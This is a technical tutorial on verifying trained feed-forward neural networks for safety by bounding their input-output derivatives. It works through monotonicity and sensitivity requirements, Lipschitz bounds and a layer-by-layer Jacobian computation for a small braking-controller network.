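# Checking Neural Networks for Safety with Input-Output Derivatives

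## What input-output derivatives are and why safety checks use them

An input-output derivative of a neural network is the rate at which one output changes as one input changes and the other inputs stay fixed. Engineers who want to put a network into a vehicle or an aircraft can compute this rate exactly and compare it with what they know about the task. For instance, a braking controller should not brake more gently because an obstacle has come closer, and the derivative of its braking output with respect to distance shows whether it would. The check works best on small networks, especially those whose inputs each have a plain physical meaning.

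### The network as a fixed function

In a feed-forward network, numbers enter at one end, pass through a series of layers and leave at the other end, with no loops on the way. Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant of its own, the bias. The total is the neuron's pre-activation, z. The neuron applies an activation function f to z and passes the result on:

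y = f(z), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and b is the bias. Common choices for f are the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise; the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps z to a value between 0 and 1; and tanh, a similar curve that ranges from −1 to 1. The network's derivatives vary from one input to the next because these activation functions are nonlinear. Without them, the layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, which has the same derivatives everywhere.

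A partial derivative is the derivative of an output with respect to one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If a network sets a heater's power in watts from the room temperature in degrees, a derivative of −50 watts per degree means that one more degree would lower the power by about 50 watts. This figure is approximate because the rate is exact only at the current temperature. The partial derivatives of one output with respect to all the inputs form that output's gradient. The Jacobian is a table of the partial derivatives of every output at one input point, with a row for each output and a column for each input. A network with five inputs and two outputs therefore has ten input-output derivatives at every point.

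Training also uses derivatives, but there the software holds an example fixed and differentiates the loss, a measure of error, with respect to the weights to find out how to adjust them. A safety check freezes the weights and differentiates the network's output, rather than the loss, with respect to the inputs. Repeatedly applying the chain rule of calculus gives both kinds of derivative.

Because the weights are frozen, a safety reviewer can examine the finished function without knowing how the training went. Zakrzewski's aircraft software patent, *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, attributes the networks' reputation for unpredictability to a confusion between training and use. Training can be unpredictable, but a trained feed-forward network always returns the same output for the same input, much like a look-up table, the stored grid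 of values that engineers had traditionally used for such jobs.

### What accuracy on test data leaves out

Developers usually judge a trained network by its accuracy on test data, which are examples that they kept out of training and for which they know the right answers. Good accuracy limits how far the output lies from the right answer. It puts no limit on the slope. Suppose that the right output for an input x between 0 and 1 is simply x, and that a network computes

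g(x) = x + 0.01 sin(200x)

The error never exceeds 0.01, which would count as excellent in many test reports. But the derivative of g is 1 + 2 cos(200x), which varies between −1 and 3. On about a third of the range, the output falls as the correct answer rises, so a controller using g would respond in the wrong direction to small changes there.

A flexible network that has fitted its training examples too closely can behave oddly between them. *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy* (Zakrzewski, 2001) says that safety-critical applications have to rule out this effect, called overtraining. The derivative helps because it gives a reviewer both the direction and the rate of the network's response. If the sign is wrong, the controller pushes the wrong way, and if the rate is too large, a little sensor noise can cause an abrupt action. An engineer can often judge both without knowing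 the exact right output, since it is easier to be sure which way a braking force should change than to know the correct force for every situation. Accuracy still needs its own test, because derivatives don't show the level of the output. For example, g(x) and g(x) + 100 have identical derivatives.

### Sensitivity and stability in the international standard

Engineers use the word "sensitivity" loosely, but the international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), defines it as the "extent to which the output of a neural network varies" when the inputs change. It defines stability as the extent to which the output stays the same. The standard deals with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a requirement.

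According to a note beneath the definition of sensitivity, a more sensitive network is *less* likely to change its outputs when the input changes are informative, which is hard to reconcile with the definition itself. In the draft that ISO/IEC (2022) circulated under the same title, sensitivity instead meant responding to an informative change. The published note looks like an editing error. The definition is worded the same in both texts, so it is safer to rely on the definition alone.

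The definition doesn't specify how to measure the variation. An input-output derivative measures it per unit of input, for very small changes, and also has a sign, which an "extent" lacks. ISO/IEC recommend a stability criterion for decisions such as classification, where the answer should stay the same under noise. They consider a sensitivity criterion especially well suited to regression, where the network returns a quantity that should vary within limits. A sensitivity criterion must include thresholds and a domain, the set of inputs to which they apply. It covers the whole domain, not just a set of examples.

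How large the domain can be depends on the inputs. ISO/IEC distinguish local properties, which cover inputs near one sample, from global properties, which cover every possible input. A local guarantee does not extend to other samples, but a global one requires someone to define which input values are meaningful. This is feasible when each input stands for something, as in aircraft collision avoidance, and much harder for inputs such as the individual pixels of a photograph.

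### Testing at points and proving over a region

A computer can work out the derivatives at one input quickly, so the obvious check is to compute them at many inputs and look for a wrong sign or an excessive rate. Such a point check can show that a network breaks a requirement, because one bad point is enough, but it cannot show that the network meets the requirement. For example, the ripple in g repeats every π/100, or roughly 0.031. If the test points start at zero and are exactly that far apart, the derivative is 3 at every one of them, although it drops to −1 halfway between. Random points would soon expose g, but they can easily miss rare faults. If a fault occupies one ten-thousandth of the input region, 5,000 random points will all miss it about 61% of the time.

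The alternative is a region bound, a lower and an upper limit that hold for the derivative at every input in a stated region. A method for finding such limits is sound if the true derivative never goes outside them. For g, the limits −2 and 4 are sound, but 0 and 3 are not. Sound limits may be wider than necessary. The derivative of g never falls below −1.5, but a reviewer who has only the limits −2 and 4 cannot confirm this. ISO/IEC therefore allow for three results from a formal method: a proof, a counterexample, or nothing conclusive.

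Many sound methods rely on a Lipschitz constant. This is a number K such that the output never changes by more than K times the change in the input:

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ K |x − x′|

For g, K = 3 is a valid Lipschitz constant because the derivative never exceeds 3 in size. The value of g at a tested point therefore differs by at most 0.03 from its value at any input within 0.01 of that point. A Lipschitz constant that holds only in some region is local to that region. Lipschitz constants limit how fast the output can change but don't show whether it rises or falls. To use the derivative at a test point to bound the derivative at nearby inputs, including its sign, a tester needs a Lipschitz constant for the derivative itself. For g that constant is 400, which guarantees that the derivative stays within 0.4 of its value at the test point only for inputs at most 0.001 away.

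Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017) illustrate the difference between testing and proof with a small robotics example in *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, though they check the network's outputs rather than its derivatives. Their network had five hidden neurons and predicted the position of the end of a two-jointed arm from the two joint angles. They trained it on angles between 75° and 105°, but wanted to prove that the predicted position would stay inside a safe rectangle for all angles from 60° to 120°. They divided this larger region into small squares and bounded how far the output could vary within each. With squares that had a half-width of 0.05 radians, the check was inconclusive. They then ran 5,000 random simulations, and none gave an unsafe output, but they did not accept this as proof because no finite number of simulations is enough.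 When they reduced the half-width to 0.02 radians, the check proved that the network was safe over the whole region.

### Average and maximum sensitivity

For each square, Xiang and colleagues computed the maximum sensitivity, the smallest number ε such that disturbing a given input by up to δ cannot move the output by more than ε. Earlier researchers had often defined sensitivity as an average, the expected deviation of the output over ranges of inputs and weights. Xiang and colleagues grant that the average works well for improving learning algorithms or choosing an architecture, but they reject it for safety verification because it is not sound.

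Over one full ripple, the derivative of g averages exactly 1, the ideal value, because the stretches that are too steep cancel those that slope the wrong way. Averaging the absolute value of the derivative prevents this cancellation and gives about 1.44, but it also discards the sign, so it doesn't show that the derivative falls to −1. A maximum lets a single extreme input determine the result for a network that behaves well nearly everywhere. That would be a fair objection in a design study, but a safety requirement that covers every input in a region has to cover the extreme one as well.

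Xiang and colleagues compute their bound layer by layer, for activation functions that never decrease as their input increases, such as ReLU, logistic and tanh. A neuron's output then reaches its maximum and minimum where its pre-activation does, so two easy optimisations per neuron are enough to find both. They then use the largest deviation in one layer as the disturbance for every neuron in the next. This can overstate the true maximum, which makes the bound looser but keeps it sound.

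Maximum sensitivity concerns disturbances of a definite size, so it is not itself a derivative, but a sound bound on the derivatives gives a sound bound on the change in the output. If the absolute values in each row of the Jacobian add up to no more than K at every point the disturbance can reach, then a disturbance of up to δ in each input changes no output by more than Kδ.

### Origins

Reverse mode, the efficient way to compute these derivatives, is older than its use on neural networks. A program starts from the result of a calculation and works back to the inputs, applying the chain rule at each step. *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (Griewank, 2012) describes several people who arrived at the method independently. Seppo Linnainmaa had the idea in 1970 and used it to estimate how sensitive a calculation's result is to rounding errors inside it. Paul Werbos came to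 it through neural networks and published a comparison of forward and reverse propagation in 1982. Griewank stresses that the gradient of a single output takes little computation however many inputs there are, but the computation needed for a full Jacobian generally grows with the number of outputs.

By the early 1990s researchers were applying such derivatives to the inputs of trained networks. *Sensitivity analysis for feedforward artificial neural networks with differentiable activation functions* (Hashem, 1992) gave expressions for the first and second derivatives of the outputs. Hashem tested them on a network that approximated sin(4x) for x between −1 and 1, and the network's derivatives were close to the true ones, according to Steppe's *Feature and Model Selection in Feedforward Neural Networks* (1994). This result is encouraging, but it covers only one smooth function of one input.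 Steppe also describes a study in which Guo and Uhrig averaged the absolute derivatives of a network to find which variables most affected a nuclear power plant's heat rate.

Jacek Zurada, Aleksander Malinowski and Ian Cloete had a similar aim in a paper appended to Zurada's *Neural Networks Modeling for Yield Enhancement in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1994). They wrote the Jacobian of a network with one hidden layer as a product of its weight matrices and the slopes of its activation functions, and noted that each training example gives a different Jacobian even though the weights stay the same. To find inputs the network did not need, they summarised the derivatives over the training set by a mean-square average, an average of absolute values, or a maximum. In one trial with four inputs, the averages correctly identified the input that affected neither output, and a new network learned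 the task equally well without it. When they deleted an input that mattered, the network could not learn the task. An average is good enough for this kind of pruning, but even their maximum would not work as a safety bound, because it covers only the training examples and not the inputs between them. Ranking inputs is still a common use of the derivatives, for example in the software package that Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz present in *NeuralSens*.

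According to *Establishing safety criteria for artificial neural networks*, neural networks in safety-critical systems had been confined to advisory roles because there was no convincing argument that they were safe. Zakrzewski's patent was an early attempt to supply one. The Global Patent Index's record of its European version (2003) dates the original US application to 16 December 1999. The patent used Lipschitz constants to bound a network's output between the points of a test grid, and its main example was software that estimates the quantity of fuel in an aircraft's tanks. The network was to replace an existing look-up table, so the table defined correct behaviour. Many reviewers have no such table, and somebody first has to state in words how the output should respond to each input.

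## Writing a safety requirement as a condition on derivatives

Engineers usually state a requirement in words, such as "the vehicle must never brake more gently because an obstacle is closer". A derivative check needs a formula with two parts, which Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) call the precondition and the postcondition in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*. The precondition is the set of inputs that the requirement covers, and the postcondition describes acceptable behaviour for those inputs. In a derivative requirement, the precondition is an input region and the postcondition is a set of allowed derivative values. The network meets the requirement if its derivative has an allowed value at every input in the region.

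### A braking controller as an example

Consider a small network that controls a vehicle's brakes. Its first input, x₁, is the closing speed, the rate at which the vehicle is approaching an obstacle. Its second input, x₂, is the gap between them. Both inputs run from 0 to 1, and a larger output y means harder braking. The engineers set three requirements for the whole region 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1:

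- R1: ∂y/∂x₁ ≥ 0. A higher closing speed never reduces the braking.
- R2: ∂y/∂x₂ ≤ 0. A larger gap never increases the braking.
- R3: |∂y/∂x₂| ≤ 5. Noise in the measured gap has only a small effect on the braking.

R3 sets the limit at 0.1 / 0.02 = 5 because the sensor's gap reading can be wrong by up to 0.02 in either direction, and the engineers accept a resulting change in y of at most 0.1. This limit covers the difference between a noisy reading and the true gap. Two successive readings of the same gap can differ by 0.04, which could change y by 0.2 under R3. Keeping that change to at most 0.1 as well would require a limit of 2.5. R3 also doesn't cover noise in the closing speed, which would need its own limit.

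None of this depends on the network's weights, so engineers can write the requirements before training starts.

### Forms of derivative condition

Most requirements of this kind take one of four forms. In the table, K is a chosen limit and ε is a small one.

| Form | Condition at every input in the region | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | ∂y/∂xᵢ ≥ 0, or ∂y/∂xᵢ ≤ 0 | R1 and R2 |
| Size | −K ≤ ∂y/∂xᵢ ≤ K | R3 |
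| Ranking | ∂y/∂xᵢ > ∂y/∂xⱼ | One more felony raises a reoffending score more than one more misdemeanour |
| Near-zero influence | −ε ≤ ∂y/∂xᵢ ≤ ε | Cabin temperature hardly affects the braking |

A function that meets a sign condition is monotone in that input: it never decreases, or never increases, as the input grows.

Singh and colleagues write the size condition with only an upper limit, ∂f/∂xᵢ ≤ K. This would add nothing for the gap input, because R2 already keeps the derivative at or below zero. A derivative of −50 would pass, although a sensor error of 0.02 would then move y by about 1. R3 uses the absolute value to limit the derivative in both directions. Together, R2 and R3 amount to −5 ≤ ∂y/∂x₂ ≤ 0, which is an instance of the range condition that Singh and colleagues define separately.

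The table's inequality for rankings compares signed derivatives, so an input with a derivative of −10 ranks below one with a derivative of 1, even though it affects the output far more. If "matters more" means a larger effect in either direction, the condition should compare absolute values. The two inputs also need comparable units. To prove a ranking, Singh and colleagues suggest checking that the largest value of one derivative in the region is below the smallest value of the other. This test is sufficient but stricter than necessary. Suppose the two derivatives are 2 + t and 1 + t, where t is a third input between 0 and 3. The first is always larger by 1, but the test fails because the second reaches 4 and the first can be as low as 2. Directly bounding the difference between the derivatives avoids this problem.

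Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, distinguish a strong ranking, which holds everywhere, from a weak one, which compares two inputs only where they have equal values. Their example of a weak ranking is that a recent missed payment should raise the estimated risk of default more than an old one. They check this by comparing the derivatives for the number of recent and old missed payments wherever the two numbers are equal. This check is enough if the network adds up separate functions of each input, but not in general. For example, suppose the score is 12(a + b) + (a − b) − (a − b)³, where a counts recent missed payments, b counts old ones and both lie between 0 and 2. The score rises with each count, and wherever a = b the derivative for a is larger by 2. But the score is 18 for two recent missed payments and 30 for two old ones, even though the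 recent ones should raise it more.

Another of their examples shows why a ranking has to come from knowledge of the task. A model can match the correct default probabilities on all its training data and still assign a default probability of 0.5 to someone with one payment over 60 days late and one 30 to 59 days late, but only 0.4 to someone with two payments over 60 days late. The first person could then lower their predicted risk by paying the second bill even later. The training data contain nobody with one late payment of each kind, so a test on similar data would not reveal the fault. ISO/IEC use the term "relevance" for rankings and warn that experts may disagree about the right order. Two networks can rank their inputs very differently and both be acceptable, so ISO/IEC recommend agreeing in advance on a way to settle disputes, such as a vote.

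For an input that should not matter, limiting the size of the derivative to a small ε is more practical than requiring it to be exactly zero. If the input runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, changing it can never move y by more than 0.01 while the other inputs stay fixed. A derivative of exactly zero corresponds to the property that Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, calls non-interference, which means that changing the input must never change the output. Wurm argues that this is the wrong specification for a trained network. If the irrelevant input correlates with anything useful in the training data, the network will learn a slight dependence on it and fail this test, typically by a margin too small to matter.

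### Why a sign condition replaces comparing pairs

In its most direct form, R1 requires that for any two situations with the same gap, the one with the higher closing speed gets at least as much braking. This form doesn't mention derivatives. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) defines monotonicity this way, by comparing the network's outputs for every pair of inputs in which one is larger. Checking this requires considering two runs of the network at once.

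The derivative reduces this to one input at a time. Let a and b be two closing speeds with a < b, and keep the gap fixed. The difference in braking is the sum of all the small changes between them:

y(b) − y(a) = ∫ₐᵇ (∂y/∂x₁) dx₁

If the derivative is never negative between a and b, the integral can't be negative either, so y(b) ≥ y(a). If the derivative is negative at some point, y falls just beyond it, so some pair of inputs breaks the rule. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) states that a differentiable function is monotone in an input if and only if the partial derivative with respect to that input is at least zero throughout the domain. A ReLU network has kinks where the slope changes abruptly but no jumps, so the same argument works piece by piece.

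The argument assumes that every value of x₁ between a and b lies in the region. Singh and colleagues call the two forms equivalent for a region of inputs, but this fails if the region has a gap. Suppose a reviewer leaves out closing speeds between 0.4 and 0.6, and y equals x₁ below the gap and x₁ − 0.5 above it. The derivative is 1 everywhere in the region, yet braking drops from 0.4 to 0.1 across the gap. A box, which gives each input a lower and an upper limit, has no such gap.

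Counts such as missed payments violate the other assumption, because they take only whole values. A sign condition that holds at all values in between still guarantees that the network's outputs are in the right order at whole numbers. But it can reject a sound network because the output dips at 1.5 missed payments, a value no applicant can have.

Pairwise comparison remains useful where derivatives are unavailable. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines the standard query language for verification tools, which has symbols for a network's inputs, internal values and outputs, but not for its derivatives. To express monotonicity, a user declares the same network twice and compares the two outputs. Some tools can also handle derivatives directly, including the α,β-CROWN verifier in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026).

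### Choosing the inputs and the output

A safety requirement may refer to a quantity that is not an input to the network. In a wildfire detector, for example, the engineers care about the intensity of the target, but the network receives pixels. *veriFIRE* (2026) adds a linear layer in front of the detector that turns a single number s into a complete image made from a chosen background and target. The check then covers a range of s. The pixel derivatives would mean little on their own, but by the chain rule, their weighted sum gives the derivative with respect to s. Each result applies only to one combination of background and target.

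The choice of output matters most for classifiers. A classifier usually computes a score for each class, and a function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A sign condition on one score can be misleading. If longer working hours raise a network's high-income score at a rate of 2 and its low-income score at a rate of 3, the high-income score rises but the probability of high income falls. The margin m, the high-income score minus the low-income score, avoids this. With two classes, the probability p of high income satisfies

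∂p/∂x = p(1 − p) ∂m/∂x

so the two derivatives always have the same sign. Their sizes can differ greatly. At p = 0.99, a margin that falls at a rate of 10 changes the probability at a rate of only about 0.1. At that point the margin is about 4.6, so if it kept falling at this rate, the network would change its decision after the input had moved by 0.46. The margin is therefore the better choice when the system acts on the winning class, and the probability when it uses the probability itself. With more than two classes, there is a margin against each rival class, and each one needs its own condition. Chen and Ye place their conditions on the score before the final logistic function, which gives the same signs as the probability but different sizes.

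If the software turns the output into a yes-or-no decision, the check should use the value before that step, because the derivative of the decision is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where the decision jumps.

### Choosing the region

A requirement should cover every input that the network can receive in use, including readings that noise pushes outside the range of true values. If the true gap is 0.99, the sensor may report 1.01, which R3 does not cover. The engineers can either extend the region to cover −0.02 to 1.02 or limit the readings to between 0 and 1 before they reach the network.

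Two studies of income prediction show how much the region affects what a result means. Both use the Adult dataset, which describes people by features such as age, education and working hours, and both check monotonicity near 100 test examples. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) varies one continuous feature at a time over its full range in the data and keeps the others fixed. The result for age therefore applies only to someone with the same education and hours as the example. Singh and colleagues vary five continuous features together over a smaller range, so their result also covers changes to several features at once.

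They set the range in standardised units, where every feature has the same spread. One of their regions covers reasonable ranges for age (33.2 to 44.1) and weekly working hours (35.5 to 45.4), but it also covers capital losses from −73.7 to 249. A negative loss has no obvious meaning here, because capital gains have their own input. A violation there might not be a real fault, so reviewers should convert the region's limits back into ordinary units before they approve it.

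### Choosing the threshold

The limits depend on the units too. If the gap scale from 0 to 1 stands for 100 metres, R3's limit of 5 allows y to change by 0.05 per metre. If the engineers rescale the input so that 1 stands for 50 metres, the same physical limit becomes 2.5.

The limit on the size of a derivative cannot be too low, because a controller has to respond to real changes. Suppose the vehicle can stop in time only if y rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as the gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2. The average slope over that range is −4, so no network could meet a limit below 4 and still brake in time. The limit of 5 is high enough to allow this, with some margin. But if the sensor noise were twice as large, the limit would have to be 2.5, and no network could meet both requirements, however it was trained. The engineers would then need a better sensor, a filter or a different braking strategy.

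R1 to R3 don't guarantee any response. A network that always returns y = 0.5 meets all three because its derivatives are zero everywhere. Singh and colleagues make the same point about a classifier that always predicts the same class, which is perfectly robust but very inaccurate. Engineers can rule out constant networks by requiring a minimum response, such as ∂y/∂x₂ ≤ −1, in the part of the region where braking has to build up. They should not require it everywhere, because the command has to level off once the brakes are fully on. R1 and R2 allow zero derivatives for the same reason.

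With a limit of exactly zero, even a tiny violation counts, though it may come from rounding. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a similar difficulty in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met the stated constraints only within a small tolerance, so in principle the judges could count both a proof of a property and a counterexample to it as correct. The organisers now check the inputs of a counterexample without any tolerance. If a slight slope in the wrong direction is harmless, it is clearer to allow it in the requirement. With ∂y/∂x₁ ≥ −0.001, for instance, the braking can fall by at most 0.001 over the whole range of closing speeds.

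### What derivatives cannot express

Categorical inputs, such as a person's occupation, have no values in between. Networks usually receive each one as a group of columns in which one column is 1 and the rest are 0. In the income network of Singh and colleagues, 81 of the 87 inputs are columns of this kind. A derivative with respect to one column describes a small change in that column alone, which corresponds to no real change in occupation. Singh and colleagues keep these columns fixed, so each result holds for one combination of categories. A reviewer can test the effect of a category by switching it and comparing the outputs. One fairness property that Wurm defines requires that changing a protected attribute not change the predicted class.

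A condition on derivatives is also poorly suited to large jumps in an input. If the gap sensor fails and its reading drops from 0.5 to 0, R3 still permits y to change by 2.5, which is 25 times the allowance for noise. Protecting against such faults requires another measure, such as a check on the sensor or a limit on how fast the command may change over time.

A requirement on the output value still needs its own test, but sign conditions extend the result from one point to others. If y is at least 0.9 at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, then R1 and R2 guarantee that it is at least 0.9 for every higher closing speed and every smaller gap in the region.

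Finally, the inputs may not vary independently. As the vehicle brakes, the gap and the closing speed both fall. The smaller gap requires more braking and the lower speed requires less, so y may rise or fall even if the network meets R1 and R2. The problem is worse if one input is calculated from others. If the network also received the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, changing the gap alone would describe an impossible situation. The engineers would have to change the gap and the time to collision together and add their effects using the chain rule. Inputs that form a time series raise the same issue. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (2023), for example, monotonicity refers to a sequence of values over a time window, not to the effect of one input on the estimated remaining life.

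## Computing the derivative layer by layer

R1 to R3 could apply to any network that controls the brakes. To check a particular one, a reviewer needs its weights. The example network has two inputs, two hidden layers with two ReLU neurons each, and an output that is a plain weighted sum:

W₁ = [[2, −1], [1, 1]], b₁ = (3, −1)

W₂ = [[1, −1], [0, 2]], b₂ = (0, −1.5)

W₃ = [1, −2], b₃ = 0

Each inner bracket is a row of the matrix and holds the weights of one neuron. With the names 1a and 1b for the neurons of the first hidden layer, and 2a and 2b for those of the second, the network works as follows:

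- 1a has the pre-activation 2x₁ − x₂ + 3.
- 1b has the pre-activation x₁ + x₂ − 1.
- 2a has the pre-activation (output of 1a) − (output of 1b).
- 2b has the pre-activation 2 × (output of 1b) − 1.5.
- The braking command is y = (output of 2a) − 2 × (output of 2b).

### The chain rule as a matrix product

Suppose the inputs change by a small amount δx. The first hidden layer's pre-activations, z₁ = W₁x + b₁, change by W₁δx because the bias b₁ is constant. Each neuron's output changes by the change in its pre-activation times its activation derivative, which is the slope of its activation function at the current pre-activation. In matrix form, the layer's outputs change by D₁W₁δx, where D₁ is a diagonal matrix of the activation derivatives. Its off-diagonal entries are zero because each neuron's output depends only on that neuron's own pre-activation.

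The second hidden layer does the same to the change it receives, which gives D₂W₂D₁W₁δx. The output layer only multiplies by W₃. Dividing out δx leaves the Jacobian:

J = W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁

Each pair DW is a layer Jacobian, the Jacobian of a single layer. For a network with n layers, the general form is

J = Dₙ Wₙ Dₙ₋₁ Wₙ₋₁ … D₁ W₁

If the output is linear, as it is here, Dₙ is the identity matrix and can be left out. *The Matrix Calculus You Need For Deep Learning* (2018) derives the rule behind this formula and notes that it looks as simple as the chain rule for single numbers, with Jacobians in place of ordinary derivatives. Unlike with single numbers, though, the order of the factors matters. Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, writes the product in the same form and calls the order crucial.

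The network in Zakrzewski's patent has one hidden layer, so the product that gives its derivative has three factors: the output weights, one diagonal matrix and the hidden weights. The patent treats a network with several outputs as several single-output functions, which amounts to computing J one row at a time.

The biases don't appear in the product, but they affect it because they help determine the pre-activations, which determine the entries of every D. Because the weights are fixed, only the D matrices change from one input to the next.

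### Derivatives of common activation functions

In the table, s stands for the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

| Activation | f(z) | Activation derivative | Possible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | z | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | max(z, 0) | 1 if z > 0, 0 if z < 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Logistic | s | s(1 − s) | above 0, up to 0.25 |
| tanh | tanh z | 1 − tanh² z | above 0, up to 1 |
| Softplus | log(1 + eᶻ) | s | between 0 and 1 |
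| SiLU | zs | s + zs(1 − s) | about −0.10 to 1.10 |

With ReLU, each D holds a 1 for every neuron with a positive pre-activation and a 0 for every neuron with a negative one. The first kind passes changes through unaltered, and the second blocks them. ReLU has no derivative at exactly zero, so the software has to choose a value. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU whose derivative is strictly between 0 and 1, so every neuron passes changes through partially.

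SiLU, also called swish, is the only function in the table whose slope can be negative. In a network that uses it, a neuron can reverse the direction of a change even if all the weights are positive. The activation function named in a description may not be the one the network uses, so it is worth checking. Moon describes the activation in one small example as SwiGLU, a related function that multiplies two separate weighted sums, but the printed derivatives match SiLU. The first neuron has a weight of 1, a bias of 0 and an input of 0.5, and its printed derivative is 0.740, the slope of SiLU at 0.5.

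Softmax does not have a diagonal matrix, because raising one score changes every probability. Blondel and Roulet (2024), in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, call it "softargmax" and regard the usual name as a misnomer. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities, the matrix that takes the place of D has the entries

∂pᵢ/∂zᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and ∂pᵢ/∂zⱼ = −pᵢpⱼ for i ≠ j

If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, raising the first score changes them at rates of 0.21, −0.14 and −0.07. These rates add up to zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. With two classes, the formula gives the factor p(1 − p) that links the derivative of a probability to the derivative of the margin.

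### Working backwards from the output

A computer could build every layer Jacobian and multiply them all together, but a reviewer who wants the derivatives of one output needs only one row of the result. Reverse mode computes that row directly:

1. Run the network forward at the chosen input and store every pre-activation.
2. Start a row vector r with a 1 for the chosen output and a 0 for every other output.
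3. Go through the layers from last to first. At each one, multiply r by the layer Jacobian: first by D, using the stored pre-activations, and then by W.
4. Read off the entries of r that belong to the chosen inputs.

After each layer, r holds the derivatives of the chosen output with respect to the numbers that entered that layer. After the first layer, those numbers are the network's inputs. In pseudocode:

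```
function derivatives(x, k):          # k = chosen output
    h = x
    for i = 1 to n:                  # forward pass
        z[i] = W[i] * h + b[i]
        h = f[i](z[i])
    r = row vector, 1 in position k, 0 elsewhere
    for i = n down to 1:             # backward pass
        r = r * D(z[i])              # activation derivatives
        r = r * W[i]
    return h[k], r                   # output and its derivatives
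```

Multiplying by a diagonal matrix only means multiplying each entry of r by one number, so real software never writes D out in full.

*Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that backpropagation, the standard method for training networks, is a special case of reverse mode. According to Blondel and Roulet, the same pass computes derivatives with respect to both the weights and the inputs, but training typically doesn't use the input derivatives. A safety check uses them.

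Few reviewers will need to write this code themselves. In PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, `jacrev(network)(x)` computes the full Jacobian at x by reverse mode, and adding `vmap` does this for a whole batch of inputs in one call. The NeuralSens package of Pizarroso and colleagues multiplies the same weight matrices and activation derivatives, and can also compute the derivatives of one layer's outputs with respect to those of any earlier layer.

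### The braking network at three points

The table shows the four steps applied at three inputs. Input A has a moderate closing speed and a small gap, C has a higher speed and a larger gap than A, and B is close to the maximum of both. The upper rows show the forward pass and the lower rows show the backward pass.

| | A = (0.5, 0.2) | C = (0.7, 0.6) | B = (0.95, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | (3.8, −0.3) | (3.8, 0.3) | (4, 0.85) |
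| Outputs of 1a, 1b | (3.8, 0) | (3.8, 0.3) | (4, 0.85) |
| z₂ | (3.8, −1.5) | (3.5, −0.9) | (3.15, 0.2) |
| Outputs of 2a, 2b | (3.8, 0) | (3.5, 0) | (3.15, 0.2) |
| y | 3.8 | 3.5 | 2.75 |
| Diagonal of D₂ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Diagonal of D₁ | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| W₃ | (1, −2) | (1, −2) | (1, −2) |
| W₃D₂ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −2) |
| W₃D₂W₂ | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, −5) |
| W₃D₂W₂D₁ | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, −5) |
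| J = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ | (2, −1) | (1, −2) | (−3, −6) |

The last two steps at B, for example, go as follows. Multiplying (1, −2) by W₂ gives 1 × 1 − 2 × 0 = 1 and 1 × (−1) − 2 × 2 = −5. Both neurons of the first layer are on, so D₁ changes nothing. Multiplying (1, −5) by W₁ gives 1 × 2 − 5 × 1 = −3 and 1 × (−1) − 5 × 1 = −6.

The network meets all three requirements at A and C but only R2 at B. R1 fails there because ∂y/∂x₁ is −3, so a higher closing speed reduces the braking. Running the network confirms this, as y falls from 2.75 to 2.6 when the closing speed rises from 0.95 to 1 and the gap stays at 0.9. R3 fails because |∂y/∂x₂| is 6, above the limit of 5. A sensor error of 0.02 in the gap would change y by 0.12, more than the 0.1 the engineers accept.

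B also shows why the order of the factors matters. All the neurons are on at B, so J = W₃W₂W₁. Swapping W₁ and W₂ by mistake would give (0, −6), and the network would seem to pass R1. No error message would appear, because the matrix dimensions would still match.

Splitting each derivative into paths helps to find the cause of the failure. A path runs from an input to the output through one neuron in each hidden layer. It contributes the product of its weights to the derivative if both neurons are on, and zero otherwise.

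| Path through | Contribution to ∂y/∂x₁ | Contribution to ∂y/∂x₂ | Active at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a and 2a | 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 | −1 × 1 × 1 = −1 | A, C and B |
| 1b and 2a | 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1 | 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1 | C and B |
| 1a and 2b | 2 × 0 × (−2) = 0 | −1 × 0 × (−2) = 0 | B |
| 1b and 2b | 1 × 2 × (−2) = −4 | 1 × 2 × (−2) = −4 | B |

Neuron 1b switches on between A and C, which lowers ∂y/∂x₁ from 2 to 1. This is still the right sign. The sign reverses when neuron 2b switches on, because this opens the path through 1b and 2b, which adds −4 to both derivatives. Neuron 2b is on wherever x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1.75, so it is off at C, where the sum is 1.3, and on at B, where the sum is 1.85.

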